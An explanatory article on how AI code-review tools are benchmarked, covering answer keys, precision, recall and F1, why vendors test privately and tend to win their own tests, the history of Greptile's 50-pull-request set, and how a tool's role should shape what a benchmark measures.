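# Benchmarks for AI code-review tools: why few are shared and how to build one

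## What AI code reviewers do and what a test of them contains

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the program. AI code-review tools use a large language model to read the change and post comments on the faults they find. Vendors and researchers have published several benchmarks that score these tools on collections of changes with known faults, but none has become the common standard. This is partly because of how companies test their products, and partly because a review is harder to mark right or wrong than most of what people ask language models to do.

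### The review process

Programmers on a shared project usually work on a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and then open a pull request, which proposes merging the branch into the main code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the page for a pull request holds the author's description, the discussion, the results of automated checks and the diff, which shows the lines the change adds, removes or alters. Reviewers comment on particular lines. The author replies or revises the code, and the reviewers look again, until someone merges the pull request or closes it without merging.

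One such exchange took place in python-telegram-bot, a library for writing chat bots. A programmer had added a check to reject badly shaped keyboard layouts, and one line of it looked inside the first row. A human reviewer pointed out that the code had not yet confirmed that the rows were lists, so the input `[1]` would crash the check instead of being rejected. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses this comment to show what a test of an AI reviewer has to recognise.

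Many review comments are unrelated to crashes. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, include sharing knowledge and responsibility for the code among the goals of review, along with catching defects. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Code Review*, refer to "change-points" instead of "defects", meaning places where a reviewer asked for a change and the author made it. In the pull requests they gathered from 12 Python projects, fewer than 15% of the change-points affected what the software does. Most of the others concerned things like documentation and style, so a tool that found every bug and nothing else would miss most of what those reviewers asked for.

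### What an AI reviewer receives and returns

An AI reviewer usually starts when someone opens a pull request. It collects the changed lines, the code around them and some information about the rest of the project, such as which parts depend on which, and passes all this to a language model. Some tools then discard the model's doubtful findings or rank findings by severity before showing them to the developer.

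Products differ in how much information they gather and how long they take. GitHub's Copilot code review can analyse the whole repository (the project's stored code and its history) and follows written instructions that a team keeps there, such as coding standards. According to GitHub's documentation, it skips some kinds of file, including logs and the files that list a project's dependencies. It writes comments marked High, Medium or Low in severity, with replacement code where possible, and GitHub says a review usually takes under 30 seconds. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a slower design. Several AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps) search the change for bugs in parallel, check one another's candidates to remove false alarms, and rank the rest. The system then posts one overview comment and comments on specific lines.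 At its launch in March 2026, an average review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25. GitHub estimates that the model's share of the cost of a Copilot review is between $0.05 and $5.

A review can also contain no comments. GitHub reports in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* that its Copilot reviewer posts none in 29% of reviews. An empty review is correct only if nothing is wrong with the change.

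Anthropic's tool does not approve pull requests. By default, Copilot's reviews do not count towards the approvals a project requires before merging, but an organisation can now turn on a preview feature that lets them count like a colleague's.

### Why their reliability matters

AI coding tools have increased the amount of code waiting for review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses activity records from about 700 software firms to compare those that adopted AI coding agents at different times. In the August version of the working paper, adoption raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but finished work did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports larger effects from the November update, with pull requests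 up 35.7% and the time from submission to approval up 56.1%. By then, 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, though people still did most of the reviewing.

Organisations disagree about how far to rely on AI code reviewers. Newman and colleagues contrast the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its coding agents forbid human review of code, with the Debian project and the security organisation OWASP, whose guidelines require human review of every pull request. Ordinary practice lies between the two. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by the review vendor CodeRabbit. In it, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote, and 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags.

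That check protects only against false alarms. A person who goes through the tool's comments will throw out the wrong ones, but will not learn of faults the tool missed unless they also read the code. Daily use therefore gives a team a fair idea of how often the tool's comments are wrong, but very little idea of how much it misses. To find out how much it misses, someone has to run the tool on changes whose faults are already known.

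Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at one large company and found no correlation between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. This doesn't support the idea that adopting an AI reviewer is enough to relieve developers. However, the survey covers only one company, and developers with more to review may be more likely to use the tools, which could hide a benefit.

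### The parts of a test

Any test of a code reviewer, public or private, has five parts: the cases, the context the tester gives the tool, the answer key, the rule for matching findings to the key, and the score. The two academic benchmarks already mentioned, SWR-Bench (Zeng et al.) and c-CRAB (Zhang et al.), define these parts differently.

| Part | SWR-Bench | c-CRAB |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 pull requests from 12 projects, half of them clean changes | 184 pull requests from 67 repositories |
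| Context | The pull request and a snapshot of the whole code base | The change, its description and the repository |
| Answer key | Alterations that reviewers requested and authors made | 234 human review comments, each converted into a small test program |
| Matching rule | A judge model decides whether the review covers each known issue | A coding agent revises the code on the tool's advice, and the test program must then pass |
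| Score | Precision, recall and F1 | Share of test programs passed |

A clean change is a pull request believed to contain nothing a reviewer should object to. Tests include clean changes to catch tools that report problems even when there are none. A judge model is a language model that grades the tools' reviews.

Each part can alter the result without any change in the tool. Context is easy to overlook. CodeReviewer, a widely used dataset from 2022, gives a model a single block of changed lines, and Zeng and colleagues object that nobody can judge from that how a change affects the rest of a project. Conversely, a product may deliberately ignore something the benchmark includes. Copilot does not review the file that lists a project's dependencies, so it will miss any fault a benchmark puts there, and those misses don't measure how well the model behind Copilot reads code.

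The harness is the software that runs a test: it feeds each case to the tool, collects the comments, applies the matching rule and computes the score. It is separate from the cases it runs. Zhang and colleagues note that their process for making cases would work on any pull request with the necessary records, so a company could make cases from its own code and run them on the same harness. A shared benchmark is a fixed or regularly renewed set of cases, with published scoring rules, on which different parties can test different tools.

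Many companies have an internal test but no shared benchmark. GitHub, for example, tests Copilot internally on code with known issues, but outsiders cannot run a rival product on that test. Even if two vendors use the same harness, their scores can't be compared when each vendor chose its own cases. Academic studies are also often hard to compare or repeat. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier review of 112 studies published between 2011 and 2019, which found 457 different metrics. Only about half of the studies had released data that others could use to repeat the work.

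### Recall, precision and F1

Most scores are calculated from two fractions. Suppose a pull request has 4 known issues and a tool reports 5 distinct problems, called findings. Three findings each match a different known issue, and the other 2 match nothing in the answer key.

Recall is the share of known issues that the tool found:

recall = 3 / 4 = 75%

Precision is the share of the tool's findings that count as correct under the benchmark's rule, which here means that they match an entry in the key:

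precision = 3 / 5 = 60%

F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 67%

F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A tool that made 100 findings on the same pull request, including all 4 issues, would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 4%. The ordinary average would be 52%, but F1 is about 8%, which is closer to how a developer would judge the tool after reading 96 useless comments.

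In the example, the three matching findings each described a different issue. If two of them had described the same issue, the tool would have found 2 of the 4 issues, a recall of 50%, and the benchmark would need a rule on whether the duplicate counts for or against precision. A clean change has no known issues, so recall is undefined and the benchmark can only count the findings the tool should not have made.

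Some benchmarks report only one of the fractions. The pass rate of c-CRAB is a form of recall, measured against the issues human reviewers raised. On its 184 pull requests, the reviewer in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored 32.1% with 1,336 comments, while Codex, from OpenAI, scored 20.1% with 324. The pass rate does not measure how many of Claude Code's additional comments were worth reading, so it is not enough to tell which tool a busy team would prefer.

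### Why a test suite cannot settle the matter

Writing code is easier to grade than reviewing it. In SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for writing code, a model receives a real project and a report of a problem, and must change the code to fix it. The benchmark then runs the project's tests. Two different fixes can both pass, and nobody has to read either one to grade it. Khan and colleagues list such pass rates among the usual measures for code generation. They also identify a gap in code-review benchmarks, which make limited use of running code for scoring.

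An AI reviewer's output is prose, so a benchmark can't score it by running it. When Zhang and colleagues gave the python-telegram-bot change to Codex, it warned that the code accessed the layout before validating its shape, so that invalid inputs "like [], , or [1]" could raise errors instead of returning False. The human reviewer had made the same point in other words. BLEU-4, an older measure that scores two texts by the runs of up to four words they share, gives this pair 0 out of 100. A benchmark builder needs a better way to decide whether two comments mean the same thing. The builder also has to decide whether the two extra inputs in the Codex comment are part of one finding or count as separate ones.

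The test programs in c-CRAB try to restore a mechanical verdict, but much of code review can't be judged this way. Zhang and colleagues began with 1,313 human comments. Only 595 raised an issue specific enough to verify, and 234 made it through the whole process. Of the resulting test programs, 192 check the text of the code for an expected change, and just 42 run the code to see how it behaves.

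A further problem is that nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with a real change, and no matching rule can fix this. A code-generation task, by contrast, ends when the tests pass. An answer key made from human comments contains only what those reviewers noticed and wrote down. Anthropic gives an example from TrueNAS, an open-source storage system. While reviewing a change to the encryption code, its tool reported a bug in adjacent code that wiped a store of encryption keys at every synchronisation. The bug was older than the change, and Anthropic says a human reviewer would not have looked for it. If no human had mentioned it, a benchmark built on that pull request would have scored a serious and correct finding as a false alarm.

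Both fractions in the small example above depend on the key. Suppose the pull request really had 10 faults, the key recorded 4 of them, and the tool's 2 unmatched findings were among the other 6. The tool's true precision would be 100% rather than the measured 60%, and its true recall would be 50% rather than 75%.

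## Why companies test privately and few benchmarks are shared

More than a dozen benchmarks for AI code reviewers are public as of late 2026, but the makers and buyers of these tools have no benchmark that they all use, as the makers of coding agents have used SWE-bench. Jai (2026), in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, surveyed the tests that vendors had published by February and found "no shared yardstick". Jai wrote the article for DeepSource, which sells a code-review tool and has published its own benchmarks, and acknowledges the conflict of interest. Qodo, another vendor, lists seven public tests in its guide *AI Code Review Benchmarks* and also concludes that there is no standard one.

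### The benchmarks that exist

Greptile's *AI Code Review Evaluation (2025)*, one of the earlier vendor tests, compared Greptile's reviewer with four rivals on 50 bugs. Five months later Augment, a Greptile competitor, published a new ranking by one of its engineers, using the same pull requests and a longer answer key (Utture, 2025, *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on large open-source projects*). Martian, which Qodo describes as independent of the products it ranks, released *Code Review Bench* in February 2026.

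Research groups have built others. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) draws its cases from Python projects. *AACR-Bench* (2026), from Nanjing University and Alibaba, combines comments from real reviews with issues that experienced engineers added. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) takes bugs from SWE-bench and turns the pull request that introduced each one into a review task. *AI Code Review Tools Benchmark* (Dilmegani, 2026), from the analyst firm AIMultiple, used a judge model and ten developers to assess four products.

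| Benchmark | Maker | Date | Size | Source of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Code Review Evaluation | Greptile | July 2025 | 50 pull requests, 50 bugs | Bugs that the projects later fixed |
| SWR-Bench | Zeng and colleagues | 2025 | 1,000 pull requests | Alterations that reviewers requested |
| Augment's version of Greptile's set | Augment | December 2025 | The same 50 pull requests | Greptile's bugs, plus issues found by hand |
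| AACR-Bench | Nanjing University and Alibaba | January 2026 | 391 human comments, plus added issues | Past reviews and 80 engineers |
| Code Review Benchmark 1.0 | Qodo | By February 2026 | 100 pull requests, 580 issues | Faults that a language model planted |
| Code Review Bench | Martian | February 2026 | 50 pull requests, plus a live stream | Human-checked issues; developers' later fixes |
| RevEval | AIMultiple | March 2026 | 309 pull requests | No key: ratings by a judge model and developers |
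| c-CRAB | Zhang, Ruan and colleagues | 2026 | 184 pull requests | Human comments turned into test programs |
| CR-Bench-v2 | Nutanix | November 2026 | 584 pull requests | SWE-bench bugs with known fixes |

Scores from different rows of this table can't be compared. The strongest systems that Pereira and colleagues tested found about a third of the known bugs, while the winner of Greptile's test found 82%, but the two tests used different cases, tools and rules.

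The makers also seem to pay little attention to one another's work. In December 2025, Utture called Greptile's collection "the only public dataset for AI code review", although CodeFuse-CR-Bench had come out three months earlier and the CodeReviewer dataset had been in use since 2022.

### Research before and after language models

Researchers had trouble sharing benchmarks before anyone used language models for review. In *Can We Benchmark Code Review Studies?*, Wang, Ueda and colleagues (2019) examined the 112 studies from 2011 to 2019 mentioned earlier and concluded that code review studies could not yet be benchmarked. Most researchers preferred to build their own datasets and metrics. Of the 84 studies that used quantitative or mixed methods, 42 had released a reusable dataset, which is the source of the "about half" figure.

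Wang and colleagues sorted the 457 metrics into 16 groups, which include developers' experience, their workload and the length of the review queue. Many of the metrics are variables for studying how people review code, so far fewer than 457 are ways to score a review. Still, with so many metrics, two studies of the same topic could easily have no measurement in common.

The newer survey, by Khan and colleagues, covers 104 papers from 2015 to 2025. The 60 papers that did not use large language models each had a different dataset. The 44 papers that did use them had 31 datasets between them, because 13 reused a dataset that another paper in the survey had already used. Sharing has begun, but only within two families of data. Nine papers reused one dataset of review comments, and the other four used data closely related to CodeReviewer.

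Neither family has become a standard test for the products companies buy. CodeReviewer contains isolated blocks of code, so a tool that reads the whole repository has no repository to read. The survey also covers many tasks, such as rewriting code in response to a comment. Only 22 of the 31 newer datasets test any part of what Khan and colleagues call peer review, which includes finding defects and writing comments about them.

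### Why agreement is difficult

A benchmark needs an answer key, and competent reviewers often disagree about what belongs in one. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found some evidence of this while studying something else. It asked four active maintainers of three open-source projects whether they would merge various changes. These included AI-written changes and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes and rejected about 15.

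The sample is small, the decisions were hypothetical, and some projects may have raised their standards since the original merge. Even so, METR asked for only one verdict on each change. An answer key requires reviewers to agree on a whole list of faults, which is harder. A builder who relies on one reviewer per pull request will get a key that another reviewer would have written differently.

Jai gives the example of a missing null check, where code uses a value without checking that it exists. One engineer will call this a bug and another a deliberate choice, because the value can never be missing at that point. Security is easier to benchmark because a public catalogue lists known vulnerabilities, each with a CVE number. DeepSource used 165 of them for its security-only benchmark. DeepSource also tried to build an answer key for general code quality from old reviews and bug fixes, but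 found the results too noisy to use.

Nobody outside the project can tell whether some comments are useful. According to *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), Martian's paper on its benchmark, a comment's usefulness depends partly on whether the code's author already knew about the problem and on what the project considers urgent. An outside expert can confirm that a fault is real without knowing either.

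Expert labour is the next obstacle. Labellers have to understand an unfamiliar code base well enough to find faults that its developers missed, and a benchmark in several programming languages needs people who know each of them. *AACR-Bench* used 80 engineers with at least two years of industry experience. For its much simpler test, Greptile read 250 reviews by hand, the output of five tools on 50 pull requests.

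The work also has no obvious end. Different people have gone through Greptile's 50 pull requests several times, and Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues report that each time they found real issues missed in the previous pass, with no sign that the list was nearly complete. They also found 41 groups of similar concerns that at least three tools had raised but that were missing from the key. Some may be false alarms shared by the tools, but a person has to check each one to find out.

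Much of the best material for benchmarks is private. A software company with thousands of developers has years of review comments and records of which ones led to changes. Atlassian, for example, has an internal benchmark of 3,492 issues that it scores against comments people have checked. To release such a benchmark, a company would usually have to release its source code and its employees' comments on one another's work. Khan and colleagues warn that their survey may describe the public literature better than it describes practice in companies, because industrial data and test procedures are often proprietary.

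Public benchmarks therefore rely on open-source projects, and often on the same few. The tests by Greptile, Augment, Martian and two other vendors, Tenki and Entelligence, all use Sentry, Grafana, Cal.com, Discourse and Keycloak. These are large, well-known projects, and a tool may perform differently on a bank's payment system or a start-up's first product.

Even if a bank were willing to publish its reviews, other companies might not want to be scored by them. Teams set different rules on matters such as naming, error handling and test coverage. Jai notes that an issue treated as critical in one code base may be accepted in another. Atlassian's engineers write that old review comments encode "team culture", which is useful to a reviewer on that team. In a shared benchmark, a tool would lose marks for not following the customs of a company that had never used it.

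### The history of Greptile's 50 pull requests

One collection of cases is the closest vendors have come to a shared benchmark. Several companies have scored tools on the same code from it, but they have not agreed on the correct answers.

Greptile chose ten bug fixes from each of the five projects and traced each bug back to the commit, or saved change, that had introduced it. In one of the Sentry cases, the code treated a sampling rate of 0.0 as if nobody had set a rate. Greptile then reintroduced each bug through a new pull request in five copies of the project, each with a different AI reviewer on its default settings. A tool received credit only if it commented directly on the faulty code and explained the effect, so a mention in the review's summary did not count.

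Greptile's own tool caught 41 of the 50 bugs, or 82%. Bugbot, from the maker of the Cursor code editor, caught 29, GitHub Copilot 27, CodeRabbit 22 and Graphite 3. Each pull request contained one known issue, so the 82% measures recall. False alarms did not affect it, as Greptile acknowledges, and in a separate table Greptile rated its own tool's noise as "High". Greptile originally presented the test as "an independent evaluation", but the current version, *AI Code Review Benchmarks* (2025), no longer has the word "independent" in that description.

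Augment took the same 50 pull requests and found that many contained further problems. Its staff went through each pull request by hand, added and corrected entries in the key, and checked them against the tools' reports. They also adjusted the severity ratings so that trivial suggestions would not sway the scores. Augment then tested seven products and calculated precision, recall and F1. Its own tool came first with an F1 of 59%, followed by Bugbot at 49% and Greptile at 45%.

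Jai compares these results and remarks that Greptile scored "45%, not 82%". The 82% is recall, while the 45% in Augment's ranking is an F1 score. Greptile's precision and recall in that ranking were also 45%, so its recall did fall by 37 percentage points, but against a much longer list of issues. If Augment's key had 136 entries, the number in Martian's later version, a recall of 45% would mean about 61 issues. Greptile's tool could have found all 41 bugs it caught in July and another 20, and its recall would still have dropped from 82% to 45%.

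Four products took part in both tests. Greptile had the highest recall of the four in both, but it led the next product by 24 points in its own test and by only 2 in Augment's. When precision counted as well, Bugbot ranked ahead of Greptile.

The products changed between July and December, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from the new key. A later test by Tenki, from May 2026, avoids this problem by using the same reviews. Greptile had left the original review comments online, and Tenki scored them against a list of 122 bugs. Greptile's reviews covered 44 of the bugs, or 36%. Since the reviews had not changed, the whole difference between 82% and 36% comes from the answer key and the rules for matching findings to it.

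| Test on the 50 pull requests | Answer key | Recall of Greptile's tool | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greptile, July 2025 | 50 bugs | 82% | Greptile |
| Augment, December 2025 | Greptile's key, enlarged | 45% | Augment |
| Tenki, May 2026 | 122 bugs | 36% (reviews from July 2025) | Tenki |
| Martian, fixed set, 2026 | About 137 issues | 57% | Augment or Qodo, depending on the published table |

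Another vendor, Propel, adopted Augment's version and described it as "externally-authored". According to Jai, Propel reported an F1 of 64% for its own tool, above the 59% Augment had claimed. Propel scored 41.6% on Martian's version of the same pull requests, according to a table reproduced by the vendor CodeAnt AI.

Martian built the fixed half of Code Review Bench on work by Greptile and Augment. Martian's paper lists 136 issues in the answer key, while Augment gives 137 and Qodo's guide gives 173, so anyone who quotes a score from this set should name the version. The other half tracks how developers respond to AI review comments on current pull requests.

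Martian's involvement made the scoring more independent, but the cases still came from vendors. When the benchmark appeared, Qodo complained that the fixed set had started out as a competitor's internal benchmark. Augment Code reported first place on it, with an F1 of 53.8% against 44.9% for the next tool. Augment may have the better reviewer, but its staff also helped to write the answer key, which may favour the kinds of problem that they and their tool tend to notice. The score cannot separate the two explanations. Martian's November paper also has one co-author from Greptile and one from Augment. The set is useful for comparing tools on identical code, but it is a weak check on the earlier results because it shares so much with them.

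### Why vendors win their own tests

Jai found that every vendor with a published benchmark had come first in it. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues repeat the claim, but they cite DeepSource for it, so it remains a single observation. Jai's survey included two tests by Entelligence, which came first in both. It had an F1 of 47.2% on 67 bugs in *The 2026 AI Code Review Benchmark* (2026) and scored 70.5% on 132 issues in *Evaluation Benchmark*. Tenki also came first in its own test, which appeared three months after the survey.

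A vendor can get this result without cheating. Jai points to the many small decisions that go into a benchmark, such as which projects to include, what counts as a real bug and how to treat a partial match. People who build a reviewer have opinions on all of these, which shape both their product and their test. Greptile, for example, gives no credit for problems mentioned only in a summary. The rule is defensible because developers act more easily on a comment beside the faulty line, but it would hurt a tool like Claude Code, which Entelligence describes as putting its findings into one long review.

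Vendors also decide what to compare. Tenki compared a new run of its own product with reviews that Greptile, Copilot, CodeRabbit, Cursor and Graphite had produced ten months earlier. Tenki discloses this, and re-scoring old reviews is cheaper than running every tool again, but the comparison leaves out any updates its rivals made in those ten months. Tenki's tool found 84 of the 122 bugs, nearly twice as many as the runners-up, but its precision was only 30%. A scoring rule that gave more weight to false alarms would have reduced its lead and might have eliminated it.

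Finally, a company can choose whether to publish its results. One that ranks poorly in its own test has reason to improve the product or change the test before publishing anything. If most vendors do this, nearly all published tests will show their makers winning, even if each test was run fairly. Propel came out ahead on a set of cases that other companies had assembled, which suggests that a vendor doesn't have to choose the cases to win its own test.

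A shared benchmark reduces this freedom without removing it. Vendors have advertised Martian's results in several ways:

- Baz announced in February 2026 that it ranked first in precision.
- Qodo announced that it ranked first on the hardest bugs.
- Butler (2026), writing for Greptile in July, announced that it ranked first in F1 on the live half, with 60.8%.

These claims can all be true, because each is based on a different measure, date or part of the benchmark. Other claims are misleading. CodeAnt AI says its third place comes from "hundreds of thousands of pull requests", but the scores it lists for Augment match, to the decimal, those Augment reports for the fixed set of 50.

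### What private tests do well

A company choosing an AI reviewer wants to know how well the tool will perform on its own code and by its own standards, which a public benchmark can measure only indirectly. Atlassian, for example, tested whether its reviewer would improve if given similar past pull requests. Its engineers tried supplying the old comments, the old diffs, and both together, and measured precision and recall on the company's internal benchmark. They could not have run this experiment on a set of 50 unrelated pull requests, because the feature depends on a team's own history.

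Private tests are also useful during development. According to Qodo's guide, CodeRabbit keeps 25 difficult pull requests to decide whether a new model or set of instructions is ready to release, and it adjusted its use of GPT-5.1 after studying the failures. Because CodeRabbit has tuned its tool on these 25 cases, they are unsuitable for ranking it against other tools.

A small team can do something similar. *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark* (ezyang, 2025) recommends that programmers collect problems they have actually given to a model and reuse them to test new models, which takes little effort beyond their normal work. For code review, a team can collect its own pull requests whose faults were discovered later. Qodo advises companies to test tools on representative internal pull requests, giving every tool the same inputs, scoring the results blind and agreeing on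 success criteria in advance. Qodo has a commercial interest in such trials, but the advice is sound regardless of which tool performs best.

A private test also lets a team give more weight to the problems it cares about. The security lead of a financial company may want to know only how often a tool misses faults that let users reach other people's accounts. An overall F1 score can hide that rate because it may count naming and documentation problems as much as security holes. Keeping the cases private also lowers the risk that a model has been trained on them, a risk Martian acknowledges for its fixed set.

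### What is lost when outsiders cannot repeat a test

Private tests become a problem when companies use them to persuade other people. Greptile's 82% score depends heavily on its answer key, but outsiders know this only because Greptile published its pull requests and left the reviews online. That allowed Augment to look for issues missing from the key and Tenki to rescore the old comments. If Greptile had released only the percentage, readers would have had no way to check it.

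When a company publishes only part of a test, outsiders may be unable to check its scores. GitLab's *Eval Dataset Analysis*, which surveys outside datasets for testing GitLab's own reviewer, lists Qodo's benchmark as public because the pull requests and the tools' reviews are available. Jai objects that Qodo had not published the planted faults, so nobody else could recalculate its scores. Outsiders can read the reviews and form an opinion of them, but they can't check whether a particular finding deserved credit.

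An unpublished answer key also makes changes in a score hard to interpret. If a vendor's score on its internal test rises from 60% to 70%, the tool may have improved, or the company may have dropped some disputed issues from the key or accepted looser matches. The company's engineers can check which happened, but customers can't, and neither can a rival who believes the test left out the faults its own product is best at finding.

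Martian publishes the pull requests in its fixed set, the answer key, the judge model's instructions and the scoring software, and says that adding another tool takes an afternoon. Even with these materials, nobody can repeat Greptile's original run, because the five products were online services that their makers have kept updating since July 2025. The saved review comments are the only remaining record of the versions Greptile tested.

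## Choosing what the benchmark should measure

The builder of a benchmark has to know what decision the score will inform before collecting any cases. A company may be deciding whether to let an AI reviewer comment on pull requests, block a merge, or approve changes that no person will read. A tool can be good enough for one of these jobs and dangerous in another, because its mistakes have different consequences in each.

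### How the tool's role changes the test

Suppose a team runs an AI code-review tool on 1,000 pull requests, 20 of which contain a serious fault. The tool flags 10 of the faulty ones and 50 of the sound ones.

If the tool only advises, a person still reads every pull request and may catch the other 10 faults. The main problem is the 50 false alarms, which waste developers' time and lead them to ignore the tool. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes how this happened with FindBugs, a program that searches code for patterns that lead to bugs. Google posted FindBugs warnings in code reviews but stopped in 2011, partly because false alarms had made developers lose confidence in the tool. Google later set a limit for automated checks that comment during review: fewer than 10% of their results should be ones that developers see and do nothing about.

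That limit also counts correct warnings that developers choose not to fix. In a company-wide effort in 2009, Google's engineers examined 3,954 FindBugs warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%. A test of an advisory tool should therefore measure both how many findings are correct and how many developers would act on. It should also record how serious the findings are. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people who review with AI help report a larger number of minor issues, but not of serious ones.

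If the tool can block a merge, it holds up 50 sound pull requests until someone overrides it. Google allows no false alarms from checks that stop a program from building, and limits those checks to correctness, not style. Missed faults matter less in this role, as long as human reviewers and other checks remain. The benchmark needs many clean changes and should score only the findings that would block a merge.

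If the tool replaces the human reviewer, 10 serious faults enter the program without anyone looking for them. The 50 false alarms do little harm, because they only send pull requests to people who would have reviewed them without the tool. The benchmark then has to measure how often the tool approves a faulty change.

Some companies already use AI reviewers in this way. At the software company Intercom, AI approves over 19% of pull requests with no human reviewer, according to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) describe a similar system at Vercel, a web-hosting company, in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. The average time to merge there fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Vercel's tool sorts changes by risk, and a person must still approve the risky ones. Companies that let Copilot approve pull requests can limit it to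 certain files, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). A test for this role should use the kinds of change the tool would be allowed to approve, because a score on large, difficult pull requests may be a poor guide to its performance on small, routine ones.

Pereira and colleagues conclude from the low recall in their tests that AI agents "should assist human reviewers, not gate merges". Low recall is a strong reason not to let an AI approval replace a human one, but a weaker reason not to let a tool block merges alongside human review. A tool that caught a third of the bugs with almost no false alarms would still be useful there.

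Results from daily use can be misleading. Meta's RADAR system automatically reviews and merges low-risk changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that, across more than 535,000 changes, developers reverted the ones RADAR handled a third as often as other changes. But RADAR's changes were selected for low risk, so they would probably be reverted less often whoever reviewed them. To separate the effect of the reviewer from the effect of the selection, Meta would have to randomly assign some of the same low-risk changes to human reviewers.

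A tool's verdict can also contradict its comments. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code changes that looked plausible but were wrong. At a high effort setting, Anthropic's Haiku model accepted 28 of the wrong changes, including 16 whose defect it had named. A benchmark that scored only the comments would give Haiku credit for all 16, but a system that acted on its verdicts would merge those changes. Verdicts and comments need separate scores if the tool will approve or block changes.

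### Functional bugs, security flaws and maintainability

Functional bugs are the easiest faults to confirm. Once people agree on what the program should do, someone can write a test that fails on the changed code and passes after the bug is fixed. Pereira and colleagues therefore limit their benchmark to verifiable defects and leave style to human judgement and linters (programs that check code against fixed rules).

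A tester can demonstrate many security flaws just as directly, by using them to read data or run commands without permission. Their seriousness is harder to judge because it depends on who can reach the code. GitLab's *Consolidate* compares six datasets for testing GitLab's reviewer and identifies security as one of the qualities that none of them covers adequately. Qodo's cases include security flaws, such as a function that accepts login tokens without checking their signatures, but Qodo did not label them as security issues. Anyone who wants a separate security score would first have to find those flaws in the answer key.

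Maintainability, or how easily people can understand and change the code later, is much more a matter of opinion, yet most review comments are about it. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) puts the share at roughly 75% in the classic studies of code review.

Zeng and colleagues sort the changes that result from code review into 11 types. Six are functional, such as corrections to logic or to the handling of unexpected conditions. The other five concern what they call evolvability, and include better names, tidier layout and reorganised code. When they built SWR-Bench, they removed pull requests whose only issues were trivial, such as documentation typos and minor formatting, which raised the share of functional changes from under 15% to 31.8%.

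The filtering sensibly gives more weight to serious problems, but such decisions can change a tool's score considerably. A tool that finds 50% of functional issues and 10% of the rest would have a recall of 16% if functional issues made up 15% of the answer key, about 23% if they made up 31.8%, and 50% if they made up all of it. Zeng and colleagues found that existing tools are in fact better at functional errors, so a benchmark should report the two groups separately and state how many issues each contains.

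Some builders try to make maintainability more concrete. In *Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes its own version of a change, and the builders compare it with the version the project merged. The differences become a checklist for the review, with items on naming, error handling, performance and the project's own programming interfaces. A checklist is easier to grade than a general impression of quality. However, the merged version may be only one of several good solutions, so a difference from it isn't necessarily a fault.

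### Project rules, missing tests and stated purpose

A written project rule can provide an objective way to judge a matter of taste. If a project has chosen a naming style, for example, anyone can check whether a change follows it, even though nobody can prove that the style is best.

Qodo's benchmark tests this directly. According to Qodo's *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review*, the company extracted rules from each project's documentation and code, and people checked them. It put the rules in an AGENTS.md file that every tool under test could read. It then chose pull requests that complied with the rules and had a language model introduce violations without changing what the code did. GitLab counts 271 rule violations among the benchmark's 580 issues, measured against 134 rules that each define success and failure.

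Giving every tool the rules largely answers the complaint that a shared benchmark penalises tools that lack information about a company's customs. But the choice of rules can still distort the score. One formatting rule accounts for 23 of the violations in Cal.com, and GitLab recommends keeping only three of them. A linter could catch such violations more cheaply.

Software can check some rules. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) tests whether AI agents that write code comply with a project's policies. Each check has one piece of code that finds everything the rule applies to and another that tests each item found. Human raters then judge whether this code matches the rule, including any exceptions. A benchmark builder could use similar checks to confirm that a test case for an AI reviewer contains the violation listed in its answer key.

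Unwritten rules are much less reliable. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, used AI agents to extract one team's standards from 4,176 review comments and summaries by 12 reviewers. The agents produced 57 checks and set aside another 16 standards because authors had objected to them. Only half of the reviewers had raised the most common rule about the code's architecture. In 65 cases, a reviewer flagged a problem in one pull request and let the same problem through in another. A benchmark builder who treats such comments as the team's rules will hold the tool to a standard that the team hasn't agreed on.

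Cate also traced 345 problems that nobody had raised in review. Later fixes touched the same lines in 20 cases, compared with about 17 expected for other new code in the same pull requests. The follow-up lasted 42 days at most and could not measure the harm that untidy code causes more slowly. Still, the result is a reason not to count a broken rule as equal to a bug.

A coverage program can partly measure missing tests. It lists the changed lines that no test runs, but a team has to decide which code needs tests, and a test can run a line without checking that its result is right. Human reviewers are a poor source of answers about missing tests. In Cate's audit, people and AI tools together raised only 14% of them, compared with 75% of the issues that called for judgement. The 75% is probably too high, since the agents derived the checks from the same reviewers' comments.

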